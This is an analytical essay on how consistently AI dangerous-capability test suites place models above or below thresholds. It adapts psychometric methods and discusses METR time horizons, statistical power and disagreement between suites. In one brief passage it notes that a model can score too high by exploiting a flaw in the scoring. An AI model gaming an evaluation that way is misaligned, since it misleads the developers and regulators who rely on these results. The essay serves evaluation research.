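The obvious way to measure consistency is to test everyone twice, but this is expensive and people remember the questions. Gonzalez and colleagues analysed data from 371 Canadian students who filled in a depression questionnaire twice in one session, with the answers laid out differently. With the usual cut score, 93% of them got the same result both times. Estimates from the first set of answers alone were lower, at 86% or 91% depending on the method of averaging across levels of depression. The researchers warn that the students' memory of their earlier answers may have inflated the 93%.

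Statisticians have looked for ways to estimate consistency from a single administration of a test. All these methods estimate what would probably happen if the same people took another form of the test. *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments* (Brennan and Wan, 2004) traces two approaches to separate 1976 papers by Huynh and by Subkoviak.

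Subkoviak's method estimates consistency for each test-taker separately, then averages the results. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks and the threshold is 31. The method treats 30/50 = 0.6 as the model's chance of solving any task in a new set. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a series of independent attempts with equal chances, then gives a 45% probability that the model solves at least 31. The probability that two new tests would place it on the same side of the threshold is 0.45² + 0.55², or about 0.51. For a model that solves 20 tasks, and for one that solves 40, this probability is more than 0.99. The average over the three models is 0.83.

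Huynh's method assumes that the group's true scores follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that can be symmetrical or skewed in either direction. It also assumes that the errors around each true score are binomial. It uses these two assumptions to predict how the whole group would score on two forms of the test.

Observed scores contain errors, so they are more spread out than true scores. Subkoviak's method treats each observed score as the true one, which often makes people seem further from the cut score than they are and verdicts seem more consistent. Huynh's method avoids this problem but needs a group large enough to estimate the shape of the score distribution.

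### Livingston and Lewis's method

Both early methods require tasks scored only as right or wrong. Many AI suites give partial credit or weight some tasks more than others. *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1995) solved this by replacing the real test with an imaginary one made of pass/fail tasks. Its method became one of the most widely used. It requires the distribution of scores, the lowest and highest possible scores, the cut score and an estimate of reliability.

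**Step 1: find the effective test length.** This is the number of independent, equally difficult pass/fail tasks that would measure as precisely as the real test:

effective length = [(mean − min)(max − mean) − *r* × variance] / [variance × (1 − *r*)]

Here *r* is the reliability, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose scores can run from 0 to 100, with a mean of 40, a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.9. The variance is 400, so

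effective length = [(40 × 60) − (0.9 × 400)] / [400 × 0.1] = 2,040 / 40 = 51 tasks

The denominator, 40, is the error variance of the real test, which is the square of its standard error of about 6.3 points. The numerator, 2,040, is the error variance that a single pass/fail task would have on the same scale, averaged over the models. Averaging *n* such tasks divides their error variance by *n*, so 51 tasks would reduce it to 40.

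The effective length can differ greatly from the number of tasks in the suite. For example, 200 near-duplicate tasks may be equivalent to only 51 independent tasks, while ten long tasks with detailed partial credit may also be equivalent to 51.

The second step converts each score to a scale from 0 to 51. A cut of 60 points becomes 60 × 51 / 100 = 30.6, so a model has to solve at least 31 of the 51 imaginary tasks.

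In step 3, Livingston and Lewis estimate the distribution of true scores by fitting a beta distribution with four parameters. Two set its shape, and the other two set the lowest and highest true scores. A simpler version fixes these limits at 0 and 1, so it needs only the mean and variance of the true scores. In this example, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036. The distribution peaks near 0.35 and has a long right tail, with about one model in six having a true score above 0.6.

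Step 4 uses the binomial distribution to find the chance of solving at least 31 of 51 tasks at each possible true score. For example, that chance is about 0.78 at a true score of 0.65. Comparing these chances with the true verdicts gives an estimated accuracy of 94%, with about 4% false positives and 2.5% false negatives.

**Step 5: imagine a second testing.** Livingston and Lewis assume that once the true score is fixed, errors on one form have nothing to do with errors on the other. A model with a true score of 0.65 then gets matching verdicts with a probability of 0.78² + 0.22², or about 0.66. Averaging over the whole curve, using the simpler version from step 3, gives this table:

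| | Second testing: above | Second testing: below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First testing: above | 13.4% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| First testing: below | 4.5% | 77.6% | 82.1% |
| Total | 17.9% | 82.1% | 100% |

The estimated consistency is 0.91, kappa is 0.69 and agreement on "above" is 0.75. The last step in Livingston and Lewis's method is to adjust the table to fit the real results. If the suite had placed 20% of the models above the cut, this step would rescale the figures to match that percentage.

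*Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993), an earlier report on the method by its developers, found that most estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values. Changing the lowest and highest possible scores altered the effective length but hardly affected the final estimates.

The reliability matters much more. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the effective length in the example would drop from 51 tasks to 26. Deng (2011) found in *Evaluating IRT- and CTT- based methods of estimating classification consistency and accuracy* that the method consistently gave estimates that were too low when it used Cronbach's alpha, a popular measure of reliability based on how strongly scores on a test's tasks correlate.

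Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, recommends a measure of reliability that also takes into account differences in difficulty between sets of tasks. If a new set is harder for every model, the models' ranking may not change, but some verdicts will change because the cut score stays the same.

### Methods based on item response theory

The binomial distribution treats a model as equally likely to solve every task. Item response theory drops this assumption. It gives each task its own difficulty and each model an ability on the same scale. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a task is

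1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Researchers estimate these numbers from the results of many test-takers on many tasks.

Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, predicts total scores from the probability of solving each task. Suppose a model's ability gives it chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three tasks, and it must solve at least two to be above the cut. The probability that it solves exactly two is 0.58, and the probability that it solves all three is 0.22, so it is above the cut about 80% of the time. Two tests of the model would put it on the same side of the cut with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For longer tests, a computer adds the tasks one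 at a time and updates the probability of each total. Lee repeats the calculation at many levels of ability and averages the results.

Rudner's 2001 method is for tests that apply the cut to the estimated ability rather than the total score. It treats the estimate as normally distributed around the true ability, with a standard error that can vary with ability. If a model's true ability is one standard error above the cut, 84% of its estimates will be above the cut, and two independent estimates will fall on the same side of the cut about 73% of the time. Lathrop provides free software for both methods in *Classification Accuracy and Consistency under Item Response Theory*.

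Lee's method gives higher figures than Livingston and Lewis's. On a mathematics test taken by 500 students, Lee estimated a consistency of about 0.88 and a kappa of about 0.74 with item response theory, compared with about 0.855 and 0.675 with Livingston and Lewis's method. Lee attributes most of the gap to what each method assumes about the second test. Livingston and Lewis's method assumes a fresh random sample of tasks, while Lee's assumes tasks with exactly the same difficulty and sharpness as the originals, which removes one source of disagreement.

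### How close the estimates come

Nobody knows the true consistency of a real exam, so the best comparisons of estimation methods use simulations. Wan and colleagues created a pool of 10,000 right-or-wrong questions and 1,000 graded questions, modelled on the American bar exam, and simulated 1,000 candidates. They varied test length, the placement of the cut scores, and the correlation between the abilities to answer the two kinds of question, which gave 96 combinations. For each, they drew 1,000 pairs of tests from the pool and took the average agreement as the true consistency. They then applied four methods that estimate consistency from a single test to 100 separate tests and compared the estimates with the true value.

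Livingston and Lewis's method was usually within 0.02 of the true consistency, as was a simpler method that assumes two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation equal to the reliability. The other two methods, both derived from Subkoviak's, could be off by 0.07 or 0.08 on the shortest tests with a cut near the average score, and their errors in kappa reached 0.10 to 0.18.

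A correction that moves each observed score towards the group average removed most of these errors. The lower the reliability, the further the scores move. If a candidate scores 80, the group average is 40 and the reliability is 0.81, the corrected score is 40 + √0.81 × (80 − 40) = 76. The corrected scores are about as spread out as true scores should be. In some cases the correction made the error in kappa 20 times smaller.

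Livingston and Lewis's method has a weakness that is especially relevant to AI. When the cut was at 80% of the available points, which few candidates reached, the method often gave a kappa that was much too low, but only if the two kinds of question measured partly different abilities. Suites of dangerous capability tests may well have both features, since they can combine quite different skills and few models may reach the cut.

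The choice of method matters less when scores are normally distributed. Wolkowitz and Smith compared three methods on two simulated and three real datasets. On normally distributed scores, the estimates differed by at most 0.02. On skewed scores, with the cut at the most common score, they ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. *Comparing the Correctness of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Gundula, 2012) used results from about 128,000 pupils in Ontario and found that methods diverged most when the cut was near the average. Estimates from samples of these pupils were accurate and precise, but the smallest sample had 1,500 pupils.

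### The assumptions applied to AI

AI developers have far fewer than 1,500 models. Suppose one developer gives two parallel forms to 12 models and finds a correlation of 0.9. The usual 95% confidence interval for the real correlation would run from about 0.67 to 0.97. In the example above, those values would put the effective test length between 16 and about 180 tasks. Testing 12 models twice and counting the matching verdicts would not help much either, because even if all 12 pairs matched, the real rate of disagreement could still be as high as 22%.

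Both calculations also assume that the models are independent, so they overstate the evidence from closely related models. Past models are not a random sample of those that developers will test next, either. Suppose nine of ten past models were far below the cut, with a consistency of 0.99 each, and the tenth was close to it, with a consistency of 0.60. The average is 0.95, but if models are improving, the next one will probably resemble the tenth, and 0.95 will be much too high an estimate for it.

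For a decision about one model, the consistency of that model's own verdict is more useful, and it does not depend on the other models. Brennan and Wan estimate it by resampling. A developer would take the model's results on 50 tasks, draw 50 of them at random, allowing repeats, and work out the verdict for this resample. The developer would do this a thousand or more times and count how often the verdict matched the original. This works with almost any scoring rule, because the developer applies the real rule to every resample. A model that solved 36 of 50 tasks, with a cut of 31, would keep its "above" verdict in about 96% of resamples.

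The method shares the main weakness of Subkoviak's, since it treats the observed score of 36 out of 50 as the model's true level. Correcting for this by moving scores towards the group average is hard here, because it is unclear which other models belong in the group.

Resampling also assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks in AI suites often are not. Several hacking challenges may depend on the same technique, so a model solves either all of them or none, depending on whether it can use that technique. Suppose the 50 tasks form ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within each group. The error variance is then three times as large, and the 96% falls to about 84%. A developer can allow for this by resampling whole groups instead of single tasks, as long as it knows which tasks belong together.

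Common versions of item response theory assume that one ability explains performance on every task, and fitting them requires many test-takers. Even with data from about 4,000 students, Lee found that 6 to 40 of the 47 questions on a science test did not fit, depending on the version. With only a dozen AI models that have different strengths, estimates of each task's difficulty and how well it separates stronger from weaker models would be very rough.

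Unlike a student, a model can usually retake the same test without remembering its first attempt, so a developer can directly measure how often it lands on the same side of the threshold. But reruns overstate consistency because they don't capture how the result would vary with a different selection of tasks.

The model from the first section, which always solved 20 of its 50 original tasks and solved another 20 half the time, shows how much rerunning the same tasks can overstate consistency across new sets of tasks. If the cut is 34, the model needs at least 14 successes on the 20 uncertain tasks, which happens about 6% of the time. Two reruns would therefore give the same verdict 89% of the time. If the developer instead draws 50 new tasks from the pool for each testing, the model reaches 34 about 16% of the time, and two testings agree only 74% of the time. The 89% figure is for an original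 set that was typical of the pool. Averaged over all the sets the developer could have drawn, reruns of the same set would agree about 83% of the time, which is still higher than the 74% agreement with new tasks.

Consistency can be estimated by testing the model on several separate sets of tasks. Suppose a developer uses five sets, and the model is above the threshold on four of them and below it on one. The five verdicts form ten pairs, of which six match, so the estimated consistency is 0.60. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five sets, and it covers only one developer's way of testing, but it does account for chance differences in which tasks were selected.

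## Why errors gather near the threshold

The consistency of one model's verdict depends mainly on the distance between its true score and the cut score. As before, two parallel testings agree with probability *P*² + (1 − *P*)², where *P* is the model's chance of scoring above the cut. With normally distributed errors, agreement rises quickly with distance:

| Distance from the cut, in standard errors | Chance that one verdict is right | Chance that two verdicts agree |
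|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

For a model whose expected score is exactly at the threshold, two verdicts agree only half the time, however precise the test. Lee found the same pattern in real exams. On a mathematics test with one pass mark, consistency was lowest for students with expected scores near that mark. On a science test with four levels, consistency dipped near each of the three thresholds between levels.

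With several levels, the chance that two testings agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the levels. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a "low" verdict, a 60% chance of "medium" and a 20% chance of "high". The chance of agreement is then 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.44, below the minimum of 0.5 for a single threshold. Developers who place thresholds close together on one suite should expect lower agreement.

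### A suite of 50 tasks

Suppose a suite has 50 independent tasks, drawn afresh for each testing, and a model has to solve at least 30 to be above the cut. The binomial distribution gives these results:

| True success rate | Chance of an "above" verdict | Chance that two verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 55% | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 65% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
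| 70% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 80% | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Two tests have less than a 90% chance of placing a model on the same side of the threshold if its true success rate is between about 48% and 70%. This range is 22 points wide even though both tests use the same kind of task, the same scaffold and the same threshold. Mismatched thresholds would add to the disagreement.

The table uses exact binomial probabilities because the normal approximation can fail on small suites. For example, if a model solves all 50 tasks, the standard formula gives an error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on this approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions.

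### One figure for a whole suite

A suite's overall consistency is an average over the models tested, so it depends on how many are near the threshold. If measurement errors are normally distributed, a model's scores on two testings differ by about 1.13 standard errors on average, and the model gets a split verdict when the threshold falls between them. If models are spread evenly around the threshold, the expected number of split verdicts is therefore about 1.13 times the number of models per standard error on the score scale.

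Suppose a developer tests 100 models, and ten have true scores within one standard error of the cut on either side, or five per standard error. About six models then get split verdicts, and consistency is 0.94. If 30 of the 100 are that close, about 17 get split verdicts and consistency falls to 0.83. The developer could then raise consistency to 0.92 by adding 100 obsolete models far below the cut, without improving the suite.

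A regulator would learn more from the suite's standard error at the cut, which shows how wide the doubtful zone is.

### Successive models and the date of a crossing

The most advanced AI models are likely to be near a threshold because developers and regulators tend to set thresholds a little above what these models can do. The European code of practice, for example, requires developers to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached. As models improve, they approach that tier, and a developer whose model reaches it will usually have a higher one already defined.

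Some new models skip the range of scores near the threshold where classification is doubtful. OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. If those had been true success rates on the 50-task suite, two rounds of testing would almost certainly have placed the earlier model below the threshold and the later one above it.

Test suites are more likely to disagree about which model crossed the threshold when successive models improve in smaller steps. Suppose a developer releases seven models whose true success rates rise from 45% to 75% in steps of five percentage points. Two parallel suites test each model with new tasks, and each suite's first "above" verdict counts as the crossing. The suites pick the same model only 25% of the time. They are one model apart 41% of the time and at least two apart 34% of the time. Both will almost certainly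 have found a crossing by the seventh model, so they disagree about when the developer crossed the threshold, not whether it did. With a new model every two months, the two dates would be at least four months apart in about a third of cases.

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, suggest that real disagreements could be as large. METR (2026) estimates that its choice of tasks often makes these horizons uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the longest horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a test suite that underestimated horizons by half would detect a threshold crossing about four months late.

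Errors in the human completion times could matter as much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Researchers can therefore know the pace of progress quite well and still be wrong by months about when a model reached a given level.

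A disagreement of this kind arose in November 2026, over a company's pace of research rather than a model's test score. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met when the pace of progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's securities filing as saying that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner had described a November filing as declaring the threshold met. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

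More evidence might not have settled whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Because the central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, a second independent assessment of similar precision would have given the same verdict only about half the time.

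### Errors in one direction

So far, errors have been as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Poor elicitation mostly lowers scores, which moves the doubtful zone. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model tests that can miss a dangerous capability but never overstate one. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of detecting a crossing is

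1 − e^(−*kd*)

where *d* is how far the model is past the threshold and *k* is the tests' sensitivity. The chance is zero at the threshold, 63% when *kd* is 1 and 95% when *kd* is 3.

Two independent suites of this kind would agree perfectly on a model just past the threshold, because both would place it below. Agreement would fall to 50% as the model became more capable, then rise to about 90% when *kd* is 3. The suites would disagree only on models above the threshold, so a regulator should treat a split result as strong evidence of a crossing. Real suites probably have both kinds of error, since a model can also score too high by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

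### More tasks

The standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many tasks. With 200 tasks and a cut of 120, the doubtful zone in the example shrinks to between about 54% and 65%. A model with a true success rate of 65% has an 89% chance of getting the same verdict twice, up from 70%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 330 tasks, or more than 2,000 for a model at 62%, and no number of tasks would be enough for a model exactly at the cut.

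The same arithmetic applies to existing benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, calculated standard errors of up to 5.0 percentage points for a test with 100 decisions, 3.6 points for one with 198 questions and 2.2 points for one with 500.

If some tasks are near-duplicates, researchers can estimate the effective number of tasks as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the number in each group of near-duplicates, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example in which groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective number to 29% of the original. A suite of 500 such prompts would be about as precise as 147 independent ones.

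### Tasks of the right difficulty

A task is most useful for telling apart models near the threshold when they have about an even chance of solving it. Suppose a new model improves on its predecessor enough to raise the success rate on tasks of medium difficulty from 50% to 62%. Under the logistic formula of item response theory, the same improvement raises the rate from 99% to only 99.4% on much easier tasks, and from 1% to only 1.6% on much harder ones.

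On 50 tasks of medium difficulty, the better model solves about six more, or 1.7 standard errors. On 50 very easy or very hard tasks, it solves 0.2 or 0.3 more, which is less than half a standard error. The standard error on very easy tasks is only about 0.7 tasks, instead of 3.5, because nearly every model gets nearly everything right. Scores from a saturated suite can therefore look precise even though they are a poor measure of ability.

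Item response theory measures a task's usefulness by its information, which in the simplest version is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving the task. Information is 0.25 for a task with a 50% success rate and about 0.01 for one with a 99% success rate, so one well-matched task provides as much information as about 25 that the model almost always solves. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) gives the standard error of an ability estimate as 1 divided by the square root of the total information. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of benchmark questions had almost no estimated information at the extremes of ability, including for the strongest models.

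In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Adding 34% more tasks in the same mix would have reduced the standard error by only about 14%, so most of the improvement probably came from the long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* had objected that just 14 tasks lay in the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. A success rate based on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

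The improvement did not last long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Thresholds of 8 and 48 hours both fall within that interval, so the suite could not have settled whether the model was above either one. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite. The choice of statistical curve also became important, as METR found that for recent models, reasonable alternatives could lower the horizon for 50% success by up to 35% and double the horizon for 80% success.

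METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are hard enough for current models, but scoring them takes up experts' time and introduces disagreements between scorers.

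Developers need results from models to choose tasks near the threshold, because they cannot rely on experts' judgement alone. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, describes results from 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

Adaptive testing chooses each task based on the model's earlier answers, keeping the difficulty close to the model's estimated ability. This requires fewer tasks, but it changes what the raw score means, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns. If every model receives tasks that it has an even chance of solving, every model will score about 50%. A developer would have to set the cutoff on the ability estimate rather than the raw score.

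A test suite concentrated around one threshold may also be useless for the next. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that developers don't start building tests only after models reach the next level.

### The statistical power of safety tests

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to plan for the smallest difference that would change their decision. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% power for the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

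The 50-task suite meets this standard for models with a true success rate of 70%, which it places above the cut 95% of the time. It places models with a true rate of 65% above the cut only 81% of the time. A developer could catch more of these models by also flagging scores in a guard band just below the cut, but would then flag more models whose true rate is below the cut.

Existing safety tests often have much less power. Kaur calculated the chance that each of eight public suites would detect a fall in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. The chance ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each of the two models compared. The 1% rate is an assumption, and these suites test a model's behaviour or safety knowledge more than its dangerous capabilities, so the figures do not apply directly to capability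 thresholds.

Checking one model against a fixed limit is easier than comparing two models. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 independent prompts without giving one. If the rate is 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, so test suites have particular trouble with capabilities that a model shows only rarely.

Kaur also shows that a more discriminating test can require far fewer trials. If an expert's attempt to get dangerous help succeeds 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% with an acceptable one, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. With prompts that produce harm once in 1,000 tries from a dangerous model and once in 2,000 from an acceptable one, the same evidence would take about 4,400 harmless answers.

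Tests with human participants are harder to enlarge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had 153 participants in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with access to language models and some with only the internet. A trial of that size with equal groups would have 80% power to detect an improvement of about 22 percentage points, and 95% power to detect one of about 28 points, if half the people without AI succeeded at the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had two groups, of 10 and 47 people.

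Developers may also overestimate the precision of their results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A model that seemed to be two standard errors from the threshold would then be only 0.8 to 1.2 away. If it were tested twice, the chance that both results fell on the same side of the threshold would be between 0.67 and 0.80, rather than 0.96.

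One easy way to gain statistical power is to give two models the same tasks and compare their results task by task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this can reveal differences several times smaller than a comparison of averages can. Suppose the same tasks are easy or hard for both models, and each model's score has the same error variances as in the first section. If the models take separate sets of 50 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 4.9 tasks. If they take the same set, the choice of tasks affects both equally, so only the run-to-run variance of 5 + 5 = 10 remains, and the standard deviation falls to 3.2 tasks. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces it to one task. A developer could use this method to compare a new model with an older one near the threshold, but would still need to know how far the older model was from the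 threshold.

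## The chance that two different suites disagree

An AI model's true score may be above the cut on one developer's suite and below it on another's, because the two suites are not parallel forms. A simple statistical model can estimate the chance that the two suites disagree, using the correlation between their scores and the position of each cut.

### The two-suite formula

Suppose a large group of AI models is tested on suite 1 and suite 2. Subtracting the group's average on each suite and dividing by the standard deviation puts the scores in comparable units, so a standardised score of 0 is average and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the cuts in these units, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two sets of scores. Assume that the scores are jointly normal. Each suite's scores then follow a bell curve, and on a plot of one suite against the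 other, the models form an oval cloud that narrows as *ρ* approaches 1.

Φ(*c*₁) is the share of models below the cut on suite 1, and Φ(*c*₂) is the share below the cut on suite 2. Φ₂(*c*₁, *c*₂; *ρ*) is the share below both cuts. Subtracting Φ₂ from Φ(*c*₁) leaves the models that are below the cut on suite 1 only, and subtracting it from Φ(*c*₂) leaves those below the cut on suite 2 only. All of these models have split verdicts, so

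P(split) = Φ(*c*₁) + Φ(*c*₂) − 2Φ₂(*c*₁, *c*₂; *ρ*)

Φ₂ usually has no simple formula, but statistical software can calculate it. If both cuts are at the median, so that *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 0, it equals 1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π), and the formula becomes

P(split) = arccos(*ρ*)/π

with the angle in radians. Unrelated suites then split on half the models, and perfectly correlated suites never split. The table gives the results for cuts at the median and for cuts that only the top tenth of models pass.

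| Correlation | Cuts at the median: models split | Cuts at the top tenth: models split | Cuts at the top tenth: split share of models that either suite flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 4% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 6% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 9% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 11% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 81% |

With a correlation of 0.9 and cuts at the top tenth, two suites give matching verdicts on 94% of models, but most of those matches are "below" verdicts. About 13% of models are above the cut on at least one suite, and nearly half of these are below it on the other. For example, a model that scores 1.5 on suite 1, where the cut is 1.28, has an expected score of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 on suite 2. That is barely above the cut, and the model has a 44% chance of falling below it. Disagreement about flagged models becomes more common as the capability gets rarer. If only one model in 100 passes each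 cut, the suites disagree on 63% of the models that either one flags.

Exam researchers have used the same joint-normal assumption to estimate the consistency of a single test. Lee calls it "somewhat untenable", although it worked well in the bar-exam simulations described earlier. It is probably a rougher approximation for AI models, because scores can cluster within a few families of related models. The formula will predict too many disagreements if the clusters are far from the thresholds, and too few if a cluster is close to them.

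### How unreliable scores lower the correlation

Measurement error makes two suites look less alike than they are. The correlation between observed scores is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where the true correlation is the one between the suites' true scores, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the suites' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.9 and both reliabilities are 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With cuts at the median, the split rate rises from 14% to 20%.

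Error-free scores would therefore lower the split rate from 20% to 14%. Giving both suites the same content but leaving the errors in place would have the same effect, because two suites with a true correlation of 1 and reliabilities of 0.9 have an observed correlation of 0.9. Errors and differences in content both mainly affect models near the cuts, so their effects overlap, which limits what a developer can gain by reducing only one of them. Doubling the number of tasks in both suites would raise each reliability from 0.9 to about 0.95 and lower the split rate from 20% to 17.5%. Adding more tasks of the same kinds would never lower it below 14%.

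### Noise, content and misaligned cuts

If scores on two suites are perfectly correlated, but the threshold is at the median on suite 1 and half a standard deviation above the median on suite 2, the suites disagree on Φ(0.5) − Φ(0) = 19% of models. All of these models score above the threshold on suite 1 and below the threshold on suite 2.

If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the suites disagree on 21% of models. About 20% are above the threshold on suite 1 only, and 1% are above it on suite 2 only. The difference between these two groups is 19 points whatever the correlation, because suite 1 flags 50% of models and suite 2 flags 31%. A regulator can therefore look for misaligned thresholds by counting how many disagreements go each way. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired verdicts, calculates the probability that chance alone would give a count at least this lopsided. If ten of 12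 disagreements go the same way, that probability is about 4%.

The difference between noise and misaligned cuts is starkest for a single model. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be its chances of an "above" verdict on each suite. If the errors are independent, the chance of a split is

*P*₁(1 − *P*₂) + *P*₂(1 − *P*₁)

On parallel forms with the same cut, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are equal, and the chance of split verdicts is at most one half. But a model whose true score is two standard errors above the cut on suite 1 and two below the cut on suite 2 gets split verdicts 96% of the time. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the standard errors, which would put the model four standard errors from each cut and split the verdicts almost every time. Adding tasks therefore reduces splits caused by noise but makes those caused by misaligned cuts more likely.

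Differences in content also cause two suites to disagree about a model each time it is tested, because its strengths keep helping it on one suite but not the other. Which suite places a model above the threshold can vary between models, since a model with the opposite strengths gets the opposite verdicts.

Some strengths are common to all of a developer's models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component, general capability, accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separates Claude models from the rest. They do better than their general capability suggests on tasks that require using software over many steps, and worse on vision and mathematics. A suite with more long software tasks than another could therefore place Claude models above the threshold more often, even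 if both suites flagged the same share of all models. A regulator should count how many models only the first suite flags and how many only the second flags, for each developer separately as well as in total.

Faults in the testing software can look like differences in what two suites test. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found 15 kinds of fault. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the test limited answers to five tokens and the server rejected any limit below 16. When the limit was 16, it scored 81.4%. On another, Qwen3.6 appeared to fail because the software stopped each answer at the first line break, before the model had finished reasoning. Rerunning either test would have produced the same low score, and other models would have been unaffected.

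A better elicitation scaffold that raises every model's score by the same amount acts like a lower cutoff score, while one that helps some models much more than others acts like a change in the test's content.

| Cause of the split | If both teams test the model again | Direction across models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The split may vanish or reverse | Both ways, if the cuts are aligned | More tasks and more runs |
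| Differing content | The split usually recurs | Both ways, sometimes by developer | Similar tasks and elicitation |
| Misaligned cuts | The split usually recurs | Mostly one way | Move one cut |

### What the correlation is for real suites

There seems to be no published correlation between two developers' suites for the same dangerous capability. One reason is that few models have public results on the relevant tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked for reported scores on four benchmarks of finding and exploiting software flaws, and found any for only two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Two models are too few to measure how closely two benchmarks agree, because any two points lie on a straight line.

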